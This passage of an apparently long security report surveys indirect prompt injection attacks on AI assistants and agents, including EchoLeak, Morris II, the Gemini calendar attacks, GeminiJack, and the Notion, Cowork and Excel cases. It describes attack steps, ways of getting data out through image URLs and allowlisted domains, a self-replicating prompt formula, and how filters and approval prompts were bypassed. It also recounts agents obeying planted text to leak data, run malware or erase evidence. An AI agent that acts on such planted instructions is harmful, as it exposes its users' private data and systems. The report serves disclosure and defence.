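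OpenAI did not comment on the case itself but referred to the measures it employs, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. Greshake and colleagues had already made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly in 2023, although the article calls the ChatGPT case the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. Tenable was trying to contact OpenAI about its own findings the day before the Guardian published, and it listed the problem as unfixed when its advisory came out.

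### Agents that run commands: Claude Computer Use and Devin

The consequences are worse when the assistant can act on a computer. In October 2024, Anthropic released Claude Computer Use, a beta feature that lets Claude operate a desktop and run commands. Within days, Rehberger built a web page with one plainly visible instruction for the computer to download and launch a "Support Tool". The tool was malware that connected the machine to a command-and-control server, from which an attacker can operate it remotely.

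Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called this "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". Claude downloaded the file, worked out on its own that it had to change the permissions to make the file executable, and then launched it. The attacker did not have to write the permissions step, just as Greshake and colleagues did not have to script the conversation with the journalist. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* treats the weakness as a fundamental design problem in agents that process untrusted data, which leaves Anthropic no single bug to patch.

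Rehberger's two-page attack on Devin, described earlier, dates from August 2025. Devin could come across the first page while researching on the web or investigating a GitHub issue. The second page made Devin expose its file server and then leak the server's new public address, which gave the attacker access.

Chang and colleagues compare this split attack with a version in which one page contains the whole sequence. Both do the same damage, but the split version is harder to detect for a defence that inspects each input separately, because the instructions amount to an attack only when combined. Each step can look routine on its own, since developers often start local web servers and sometimes expose one to the internet to show a colleague their work.

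Greshake and colleagues had described a related technique in 2023, in which a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In their remote-control test, a model in a mock application went back to the attacker's server for new commands. With either method, an attacker can change the text fetched later after planting the first page, so investigators may find different instructions from those the agent read.

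### AI browsers

An AI browser combines an AI assistant with the browser in which the user is already logged in to email, shops and banks. In August 2025, the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, that used instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. The instructions were behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks it. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail account, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity released a fix, but Brave found in later tests that it was incomplete.

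*ChatGPhish*, from the security company Permiso in May 2026, targets users who ask ChatGPT to summarise the page open in their browser. Permiso demonstrated it in Firefox, but the weakness is in how ChatGPT displays its answers. Instructions added to the page required the summary to follow a format ending with a section for account notices. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by a fake security alert with a working link to the attacker's site.

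In a second version, the alert contained a QR code. The user scans it with a phone, so the desktop browser's checks for suspicious addresses don't apply. A third version loaded an image from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the summary. Permiso's leak contained much less than Rehberger's Bing Chat leak, which included the contents of the page. The phishing works only if the user clicks or scans, but the alert appears in ChatGPT's own interface, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

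Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied a day later that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a more detailed report on 1 May, which OpenAI first classified as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso published its research on 29 May, and its timeline lists no fix. Microsoft had restricted automatic image loading in Bing Chat three years earlier.

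The case also falls between two categories in the count, repository content and web pages. Permiso first added the text to a README, the introductory file of a GitHub project, which is repository content under the counting rule. It then repeated the attack on an ordinary web page that it hosted, to show that the attack did not depend on GitHub.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in the Claude extension for Chrome that Manifold Security reported in July 2026. The extension offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, and it doesn't check whether the click is real. Any other extension in the same browser can forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, rising to critical if the user has let Claude act without asking. The case resembles a web-page injection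 but should not be added to the web-page total, because the attacker needs a malicious extension on the victim's machine and plants no text for Claude to read.

### Agent data injection: text that poses as trusted data

In most of the attacks so far, the planted text contains an instruction. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described an alternative they call agent data injection, in which the planted text contains false information that the model acts on while doing exactly what the user asked.

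They divide what the agent reads into trusted data, which the tool itself produces, and untrusted data, which outsiders can write. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the body can contain anything. Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which is always added to D_U. In ordinary instruction injection, the model responds as if A were part of I:

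LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it responds as if A were part of D_T:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + A, D_U))

The attacker imitates the punctuation and labels that separate one item of data from the next. A conventional program escapes such characters inside an email, marking them as content, and then treats them as plain text. A language model has no strict parser, so it may treat even an escaped or slightly wrong separator as a real one.

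One attack on browser agents exploits the numbers they assign to page elements. These agents number elements in order, so an attacker can predict that, for example, the "Buy Now" button on a shopping page will be number 3. The attacker posts a product review containing a line that looks like the agent's own entry for a "Read More" button, also numbered 3. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to click "Read More" to see the rest, but the agent looks up number 3 and buys the product.

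The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's coding agent Antigravity (which can also browse) and the agent Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation but didn't specify which element it was about to click. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas uses random identifiers that an attacker can't easily guess.

Choi and colleagues used the same idea against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one attack, a comment on a GitHub issue contained what looked like a second comment from the project's maintainer, recommending a command. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so the agent ran the command. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record showing that the agent had already fetched and read harmless code, and the agent merged the real, malicious code without looking at it. These two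 attacks enter through repository content and the review enters through a web page, so attackers can use agent data injection through several surfaces.

Choi and colleagues measured success rates across six models of 31.3 to 43.3 per cent when the planted text imitated JSON, a common data format, and 33.3 to 100 per cent when it imitated web page data. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, ordinary instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while agent data injection succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time, though the attacker has to know the agent's data format. The gap makes sense because a filter that looks for commands detects none in the planted data, and a check on whether the agent is still pursuing the user's task passes.

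Random identifiers help only where the data consists of labelled fields. Removing the separators from outside content also works, but it makes the agent much less useful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when Choi and colleagues wrote their paper.

They classify the technique as a form of indirect prompt injection. Under a strict reading of the definition used here, it doesn't qualify, because the model never treats the planted text as an instruction. A count of exploits from late 2026 onwards will have to decide whether to include such cases, since the choice could change the totals for web pages and repositories. The 36-case table is unaffected because it ends in January 2026.

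### Links

HashJack, which the security company Cato Networks published in November 2025, puts instructions in the fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign. Browsers normally use the fragment to jump to a section of a page and don't send it to the website, but an AI browser may pass the whole address to its assistant along with the page. The attacker adds a # and instructions to the address of a legitimate site, then gets the victim to open the link and ask the assistant a question.

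The attack doesn't change the site, and the site's owner has no way of noticing it. *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*, a commentary on Cato's findings, notes that network and server defences can't see the URL fragment because it never leaves the browser. The technique affected Copilot in Edge, Gemini in Chrome and Comet. Google called this "expected behaviour".

Other link attacks put a complete prompt in the URL. ChatGPT's web interface accepted a question in a parameter called "q" and submitted it as soon as the page loaded, without asking the user to confirm. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* shows that one click on such a link could make ChatGPT save an attacker's instruction to its memory, where it could affect later conversations.

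Reprompt, which the security company Varonis published in January 2026, used the same parameter in links to Microsoft's Copilot. One click opened Copilot in the victim's logged-in session and ran the attacker's prompt. The prompt made Copilot fetch further instructions from the attacker's server and send personal data back. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published.

Reprompt doesn't fit the distinction between direct and indirect injection. The text arrives in the user's own message, so Damianakis and Psounis, who classify by position, would have to call it direct. But the user didn't write it and is the victim, which makes it indirect by Brodt and colleagues' test. Position still matters for defence, because a system that gives web pages less authority than the user would give this prompt the user's full authority.

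HashJack is closer to ordinary indirect injection, because the assistant receives the address as information about the page. But the attacker plants nothing on the page, and the injected text reaches only people who open that link.

Links are also hard to classify under the counting rule. A link has to reach the victim by email, in a chat or on a web page, and a strict reader could count the exploit under whichever of those carried it. Neither HashJack nor Reprompt depends on the delivery method, so counting links as their own surface avoids guessing how the link arrived.

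## How do injections enter through email, invitations, chat messages and forms?

An attacker who sends an email, invitation, chat message or form entry doesn't have to wait for a visit to a web page, because the victim's systems store the text among the data that the assistant searches. In all but one of the main cases below, the attacker needed no account in the victim's organisation, only an email address or a public form. The text has no effect until the user asks the assistant for something, which may have nothing to do with the attacker.

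### From mailbox to model

Many of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's input. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes the usual design. The software converts each stored message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When the user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and gives the model the question along with the stored messages whose vectors are most similar. The ranking depends only on similarity, so a stranger's email ranks as high as an equally similar one from a colleague.

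The attacker therefore has to get the text stored and then retrieved for a question the attacker can't see. The attacker can rely on requests that cover everything recent, such as a summary of the inbox, or write text that resembles many likely questions.

| Case | Who could write | What made the assistant read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris II (researchers' own email assistant, 2024) | Anyone who could email the victim | Drafting a later email or reply |
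| Slack AI (2024) | Any member of the same Slack workspace | A question that Slack AI answered by searching public and private channels together |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Anyone who could email the victim or share a document | A request about that email or document |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025) | Anyone who could email the victim | A question for which the search returned the email |
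| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce, 2025) | Anyone who could fill in a web form | A later query that retrieved the entry |
| Invitation Is All You Need (Google's Gemini, 2025) | Anyone whose invitations the victim's calendar accepted | A question about upcoming events |
| ShareLeak (Microsoft Copilot Studio, 2026) | Anyone who could fill in a web form | The agent's processing of form entries |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT, 2026) | Anyone who could email the victim | A routine task such as summarising the inbox |

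### EchoLeak, step by step

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read the mail and files of the employee using it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from published material in *EchoLeak*. They didn't reproduce it, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions are inferences because Microsoft's filters are proprietary.

The attack got past three controls: a classifier that screened incoming text for injections, a filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy that limited the domains from which the browser could load images.

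1. **Arrival.** The attacker sends an email with no attachment, only text worded as a business request to the human recipient. The classifier lets it through. According to Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*, the email never mentions Copilot or AI.
2. **Retrieval.** Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and the search returns the email among the relevant material. To improve the odds, the attacker can send one long email that the software splits into many pieces, or several emails that match likely questions. TechWorm reports that Aim's researchers call this "RAG spraying".
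3. **Collection.** The instructions make Copilot pick out the most sensitive details in its context and write them into a web address on the attacker's server. They also stop Copilot from citing the email, so the employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.
4. **The link filter.** The filter recognised links in the common format, with the address right beside the link text. It missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this stage the employee would still have had to click.
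5. **The image.** Browsers load images without a click, so the attacker has Copilot output an image at that address instead of a link. The content security policy would block the attacker's domain.
6. **The proxy.** The policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other addresses. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

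"Zero-click" describes steps 5 and 6. The employee never has to open the email or follow a link, but does have to use Copilot.

Reddy and Gujral point out that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, though some of that mail is relevant. They also rate eight defences against the parts of the attack, but these ratings are less reliable. They attribute some of them to "our tests" but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also write that separating outside text from internal text could have blocked EchoLeak, yet they rate that defence as failing against the final leak.

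Aim reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun work on it by April, deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim published its research. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as critical, 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. Microsoft's official description mentions "AI command injection" but not email.

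Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Outsiders can't easily check this because the attack ran through Microsoft's own services. The flaw stayed open for about four months after it was reported to Microsoft.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production system. Willison considered it an extended version of attacks already published against a dozen products, and the 2023 Bing Chat attack, which leaked data through an image, supports his view. But the Bing Chat attack only worked while the user had the poisoned page open, whereas EchoLeak didn't require the victim to open the attacker's content at all.

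### The earlier leak from the same product

In August 2024, Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with instructions in an email or a shared document. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how the instructions took effect once the user asked Copilot about that email or document. Copilot then searched for other emails without the user asking, and in one demonstration it looked for login codes for the user's Slack account.

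Microsoft had already stopped Bing Chat from loading images from arbitrary sites, so Rehberger needed another way to get the data out. He used "ASCII smuggling", in which the model writes the data in invisible Unicode characters inside a link. The planted text included an example of the encoding for Copilot to follow. The link looked harmless, but the attack required the user to click it.

Rehberger at first reported only the invisible characters, on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He replied that the issue would be more severe as part of an exploit chain, and in February he submitted a complete attack that extracted sales data. By July his exploits no longer worked, and Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links. Microsoft didn't answer his request for details of the fix. If the fix was to remove links, the later EchoLeak attack exploited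 a gap in it.

Other researchers demonstrated email attacks on Copilot the same month. Willison (2024) linked to materials from Michael Bargury's talk at the DEF CON conference, including a demonstration in which hidden text in an email took control of Copilot when the user asked for a summary. Adversa AI describes a session at the Black Hat conference in which an email the victim never opened could make Copilot search for data or change banking details in an answer. Microsoft compared the risk to other "post-compromise" techniques, which an intruder can use after breaking in, and issued no CVE identifier.

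The dispute was about whether the behaviour was a vulnerability. Microsoft's comparison fits poorly because the attack starts with an email from a stranger and needs no prior break-in. Ten months later, EchoLeak, which worked in a similar way on the same product, received a severity score of 9.3. Adversa AI emphasizes this contrast, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells security for AI agents. Still, the two official outcomes are hard to reconcile.

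### Emails that copy themselves

Greshake and colleagues mocked up an email worm in 2023. An assistant read an email, looked up the user's contacts and sent each of them a copy. The researchers simulated the mail system by feeding its responses to the assistant.

Morris II, from March 2024, is a fuller version. Cohen and colleagues define its core as a self-replicating prompt with three parts: j, a jailbreak that makes the model comply; r, an instruction to copy the text into the output; and m, a malicious task. For a model G:

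G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here ‖ joins pieces of text, pre and suf are harmless surrounding text, and p₂ is the result of the malicious task, such as a list of private details from other emails. Because the output repeats j, r and m, it can serve as the next attack.

The victim's assistant stores the attacker's email in its database. When the victim later asks the assistant to draft an email or a reply, its database search may return the poisoned message, and the draft then contains a copy of the prompt plus the private details. The recipient's assistant stores that email in turn. The attack works only if the application stores incoming messages automatically, uses retrieval to write new ones, and exchanges messages with other copies of itself.

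Cohen and colleagues argue that the assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Workspace meet these conditions, but they tested only an assistant they had built, to avoid releasing a worm. They used a research collection of real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees. The worm reached a new assistant about once in every five emails generated, though that rate comes from one configuration. The result shows that such a worm is feasible, but nobody has reported one spreading through public email.

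No vendor had a specific product flaw to fix. Cohen and colleagues notified OpenAI, Google and LangChain, which makes tools for building such applications, and proposed a filter. It checks whether a model's output resembles its input too closely, because a prompt that copies itself makes the two similar. In their tests the filter caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless messages, so in a mailbox with almost no worms, nearly all its alarms would be false.

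ZombieAgent used a similar design against a commercial product, ChatGPT with connectors to services such as Gmail and Outlook. Hidden instructions in an email took effect when the user asked for something routine, such as a summary of the inbox. Adversa AI reports that ChatGPT then saved the attacker's rules in its long-term memory and followed them in every later session. It also reports that ChatGPT could forward the payload to new recipients, but doesn't report an outbreak.

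ZombieAgent also got around protections OpenAI had added after ShadowLeak, an earlier email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In ShadowLeak, the agent itself sent the data from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer has no monitoring, so the attack needed no image or link in the user's browser. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in September 2025 and ZombieAgent in December 2025, although Brodt and colleagues date ZombieAgent to January 2026. Neither has a CVE identifier, so a count based on vulnerability databases would include EchoLeak but omit both.

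### Calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or, in some variants, the name of a shared document. The attacker needs the victim's email address. A calendar setting controls whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default but offer no figures. They also note that the attacker could be a known sender, such as a spouse or an employer.

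Gemini had a safeguard that should have limited the damage. A central model, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email or smart-home devices. Only the orchestrator can launch an agent, and it receives each agent's output but not the rest of that agent's context. A poisoned invitation therefore couldn't launch the smart-home agent directly.

Nassi and colleagues got around this by delaying the action. When the user asked about the week's events, the calendar agent's output included an instruction to act once the user typed a word such as "thanks". That output entered the orchestrator's context, so when the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator launched the smart-home agent, which opened the windows or switched on the boiler. On Android phones, the same method could open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, or start a Zoom call that streamed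 video of the user. Nassi and colleagues call these "1/2-click" attacks because they depend on an action users already perform several times a day.

They scored 14 scenarios by impact and likelihood. Impact is the worst of four ratings (financial, operational, safety and privacy), and likelihood is the average of six factors, such as the skill and equipment the attacker needs. Likelihood fell in the top band for 13 of the 14, so the ranking mostly reflects impact.

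According to the abstract, 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the scores listed in the text give 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. For three scenarios (phishing, disinformation and a worm), the text describes how the attack would work or cites earlier research instead of reporting a test. Excluding them gives 8 of 11, or 73 per cent, though Nassi and colleagues don't say they calculated it that way. The scores also describe potential harm more than demonstrated harm. Email theft counts as critical, for example, but the test sent out only an email's subject line.

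The paper is also inconsistent about the surface. Its summary table lists a Google document as the entry point for the first four scenarios, but according to the text, the tests in that class used invitation titles. Brodt and colleagues list the whole study under calendar invitations, which fits most of the tests.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement included in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but said that before publication it had added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that detect injections. "Theoretical" understates the work, because the researchers had filmed the attacks on their own Gemini accounts, although they attacked no one else.

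Nassi and colleagues estimated the remaining risk by scoring their own proposed defences, not by testing Google's fixes. They concluded that their defences would lower every risk to medium or below. The likelihood score with those defences is 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 upper limit of the "unlikely" band. One more point on any of the six factors would raise the likelihood by a band and return the worst scenarios to high risk.

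Researchers were still using invitations in 2026. Adversa AI describes a March 2026 attack on the Comet browser that began when the user asked Comet to accept a meeting invitation. The invitation led Comet to an attacker's page, where further instructions made it search the user's local files and send out their contents.

### Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's chat messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (August 2024) describes an attacker who posts in a public channel and obtains data from private channels that the attacker can't read. The attacker needs an account, because a "public" channel is public only within the workspace. The victim doesn't need to have joined the channel or know it exists.

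In Willison's (2024) example, the victim has an API key (a password used by software) in a private channel. When the victim asks Slack AI about the key, the search also returns the attacker's message. Slack AI then displays a link whose address contains the key, and the key leaks if the victim clicks the link. On 14 August, Slack AI started reading uploaded files as well as messages, which presumably let an outsider plant text in a file that an employee then uploaded.

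Slack disputed part of the finding. PromptArmor quotes its reply that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, including channels they have not joined, and Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection* reports that Slack considers this intended behaviour. The reply describes Slack's search fairly, but PromptArmor's complaint was that a public message could control an answer containing private data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published. It treats the attacker as an insider, which makes Slack AI a weaker example than email of a surface open to outsiders, although insiders do leak company data. CurXecute, the other chat-message case in the 36-case table, used a message to reach the coding agent Cursor through a connected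 tool.

### Web forms

Anyone can fill in a company's public forms, and the entries often go straight into internal records. ForcedLeak, from July 2025, used a Web-to-Lead form, which adds website visitors to Salesforce as potential customers. Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, reads those records. Brodt and colleagues report that the entry, like a poisoned email, takes effect only when a query retrieves it.

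The attacker got customer data out through an expired domain, bought for $5, that was still on Salesforce's list of permitted domains. EchoLeak got around the same kind of control through a Microsoft service that would fetch any address. Both lists worked as designed, but each permitted an unsafe destination.

PipeLeak, an attack Capsule Security disclosed in 2026, also entered Agentforce through a lead form, so any changes Salesforce made after ForcedLeak had not closed that route. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email (Claw Times, 2026).

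Capsule also found ShareLeak, in Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The attacker entered text in the comment field of a public SharePoint form. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions, so the agent could treat text that imitated a system message as a real one. The agent then collected customer data and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook. Adversa AI reports that software meant to stop data leaks didn't react, because sending an email through Outlook is a legitimate action. It also reports that data was sent out even in runs where Microsoft's safety system had flagged the request.

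Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Its severity score of 7.5 is lower than EchoLeak's, although it requires even less of the attacker, who needs neither an address nor prior contact with the target. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classifies it as command injection by an unauthenticated attacker and does not mention a form in its description.

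Claw Times also claims that the patch didn't fully stop data from leaking, but the other accounts don't support this. Adversa AI lists the flaw as fixed in January 2026. It describes data leaking despite a safety warning as part of the original flaw, which may be the source of the claim.

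## How do injections enter through documents and images?

A document reaches an assistant either when someone shares it and the assistant's search later finds it, as with a stored email, or when the user uploads it. Of the three document cases in the 36-case table, GeminiJack used a shared document, and Notion AI and Claude Cowork involved uploads.

An injection in a shared document can work without the victim opening it, but the document has to be stored and then retrieved for somebody's question. An uploaded file doesn't need to be retrieved, because the user gives it to the model directly. The attacker can also guess the user's request fairly well, since people upload a CV to assess a candidate and a setup guide to set something up. But the attacker has to get a person to accept the file, and the injected text normally acts only in the session where the user supplies it.

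### A shared document: GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise is Google's assistant for companies. Each organisation chooses which sources the assistant may search, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and the assistant then has access to them for every question an employee asks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma Security published an exploit for Gemini Enterprise on 8 December 2025.

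Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, quotes Noma's description of the steps:

1. The attacker shares a normal-looking Google Doc with someone in the organisation. Its text includes instructions to search for terms such as "budget" or "acquisition" and to load the results into an image address on the attacker's server.
2. An employee asks Gemini something routine, such as where to find the fourth-quarter budget plans. The search returns the attacker's document along with the real ones.
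3. Gemini follows the instructions and searches every source it has permission to read.
4. The results leave through the image in Gemini's answer, as in EchoLeak.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* adds that the attacker could share the document without triggering a notification, and that the employee still received the information they had asked for. Google confirmed Noma's account to SecurityWeek. Paganini writes that one injection could take years of email and whole document repositories, but this is an upper limit based on what Gemini could search, not a measured amount.

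The accounts differ on how long the flaw went unfixed. Paganini gives the date of Noma's report as "05/06/25", which SecurityWeek evidently read as May and Infosecurity Magazine as June. Google confirmed receipt in August, and the full fix arrived shortly before publication. Paganini says Google acted quickly, but the fix took about half a year on either reading of the date.

Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search index and separated the product from Vertex AI Search, a related service with the same flaw. This was a more fundamental change than Microsoft's fix for the Bing Chat leak, which blocked one image address. Noma's example uses a Google Doc, which supports counting GeminiJack as a document exploit, although the same instructions also worked from an invitation or an email.

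### Uploaded files: Notion AI and Claude Cowork

In September 2025, a day after Notion, a workspace application for notes and databases, released AI agents, the researcher Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with white text on a white background could make an agent leak a client list. Willison writes in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that the agent joined the clients' names and revenue figures into one string, added it to a web address and passed that address to its search tool. Notion then required users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them (The Decoder, 2025).

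PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published in January 2026, describes an attack that bypassed an approval step. A user uploads a candidate's CV and asks Notion AI to update the notes in a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the CV makes Notion AI put the tracker's contents into an image URL and insert the image into the page. Notion displays a prompt for the user to approve or reject the external site, but it has already saved the edit, so the browser has already requested the image. That request sends the attacker the tracker's contents, including salary expectations and candidate feedback, whatever the user chooses.

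PromptArmor reported this on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Five days later, HackerOne's staff closed the report as not applicable, before it reached Notion. PromptArmor published on 7 January, and Notion had a fix in place that night.

Notion also had a language model scanning uploads for malicious text. PromptArmor argues that an injection could manipulate this model too, but it focused on how data leaves the system. Its demonstration is therefore strong evidence that the approval step was faulty, but it shows little about how easily a poisoned CV gets past the scanner.

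PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, also from January 2026, describes an attack on Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, released as a preview two days earlier. The victim gives Cowork access to a folder of property files, then uploads a Word document found online that poses as a skill for analysing them. Hidden text in the document makes Cowork send the largest file to Anthropic's file-upload service using the attacker's access key, which puts the file in the attacker's account. The virtual machine where Cowork ran its code blocked almost all outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

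Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. PromptArmor demonstrated the folder attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, resisted injections better but leaked customer records through the same weakness when a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gave no success rate for either test. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports five successes in five attempts against a similar Microsoft product, but that attack used an actual skill file, so it belongs under skills in the count. PromptArmor says the Claude attack would have worked with an ordinary document, so the case can reasonably stay under documents.

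### A manual that the user wants the agent to follow

In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer tested Claude Computer Use with a user request to open a PDF and set up the environment it described. Claude refused when the PDF contained a plainly destructive command. HiddenLayer then disguised the command with two simple encodings, included instructions for decoding it, and added that the machine was a virtual environment for security testing. Claude decoded the command and ran it.

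It is hard to say whether this attack counts as prompt injection, because the user did want Claude to follow the document but hadn't asked for the destructive step and couldn't have recognised it without decoding it. Chang and colleagues classify the attack as on-topic because the command was disguised as part of the requested setup. A defence that looks for departures from the user's task would have little to detect.

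Chang and colleagues also describe an attack, which Rehberger published in 2026, that planted instructions in an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised the document as asked, then followed the planted instructions and asked whether the summary had been helpful. Answering either yes or no caused Copilot to save a malicious instruction to memory. Nassi and colleagues had to guess that a Gemini user would say "thanks", whereas Rehberger's document made Copilot ask for the reply that triggered the attack.

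### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet holds text from many authors, and hardly anyone reads every cell. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists the usual sources of this text: data copied from websites, templates from suppliers, inbound emails converted into rows, and exports from customer or hiring systems whose free-text fields outsiders can fill in. Excel's older protections against malicious files target macros (small programs inside a workbook), so they don't react to instructions written as text in a cell.

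PromptArmor's *CellShock* (November 2025) describes an attack on Claude for Excel that begins when a user copies a table of industry growth figures into a financial model. The table contains instructions, in blue text on a blue background, for calling a purported image generator with Excel's IMAGE formula, which loads a picture from a web address. When the user asks for a chart comparing the company with its industry, Claude summarises the confidential model, writes the summary into the attacker's web address and inserts the formula.

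Claude asked for permission, but the request was labelled "Add visualization" and didn't show the address. In some runs Claude also erased the evidence by accident. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that the formula had failed, and replaced it with an ordinary chart after the data had already been sent.

PromptArmor retested the product six days later. Anthropic had added a clearer warning about outside requests, but it didn't always appear, and it didn't display invisible Unicode characters that could carry data. The new default model, Opus 4.5, was much harder to manipulate, but the attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which users could select. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it also acknowledged the improvements. A nearly identical attack worked on Ramp Sheets AI, a spreadsheet that inserted formulas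 without user approval. PromptArmor disclosed it in February 2026, and Ramp fixed it on 16 March.

Chang and colleagues describe another spreadsheet attack by Rehberger, published in July 2026, in which the assistant doesn't need a formula or a tool. A command-line program uses a language model to answer questions about a customer list, and one cell contains an instruction that applies when the user asks about a customer called Johann. The model then collects details from other rows and prints them inside an ANSI escape sequence, a string of characters that a terminal treats as a command and doesn't display. Apple's Terminal responded to this particular sequence by looking up a domain name that contained the stolen details, which sent them to whoever ran the server for that domain.

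The model only produced text, and the leak came from the software that displayed it, so a control that inspects the agent's tool calls would find nothing wrong. Embrace the Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* listed the Terminal behaviour in 2024 among the risks of printing a model's output unfiltered. Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026) reports that Apple has fixed it. The fix blocks this leak, but a cell can still carry instructions.

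HiddenLayer's PDF, the first Notion attack and Claude for Excel fall within the period of the 36-case table but don't appear in it. Adding them would raise documents from three cases to as many as six, level with repositories, though the Excel case would count under web pages if the user copied the table from a site. The ranking shouldn't change on this basis, because the table also omits the ShadowLeak email attack and the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet, and an equally thorough search for the other surfaces would raise their counts too.

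### How files hide text, and why the model still reads it

PDF and Word files store text along with its formatting, such as font, size, colour and position. A viewer applies that formatting, so readers cannot see white text on a white page. Software that prepares a file for a language model usually extracts the text and drops most of the formatting, so a sentence hidden this way reaches the model as plain text, indistinguishable from the paragraphs around it.

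| Technique | What a person sees | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the colour of the background | Blank space | Notion AI (white), Claude for Excel (blue) |
| One-point type with lines squeezed together | At most a slightly wide gap | Claude Cowork |
| A picture laid over the text | The picture | Notion AI, where a white square covered text that was already white |
| A text layer behind a scanned page | The scan | None of the cases above |
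| Metadata, such as a file's description field | Nothing, unless the viewer shows it | An example constructed by Chang and colleagues |

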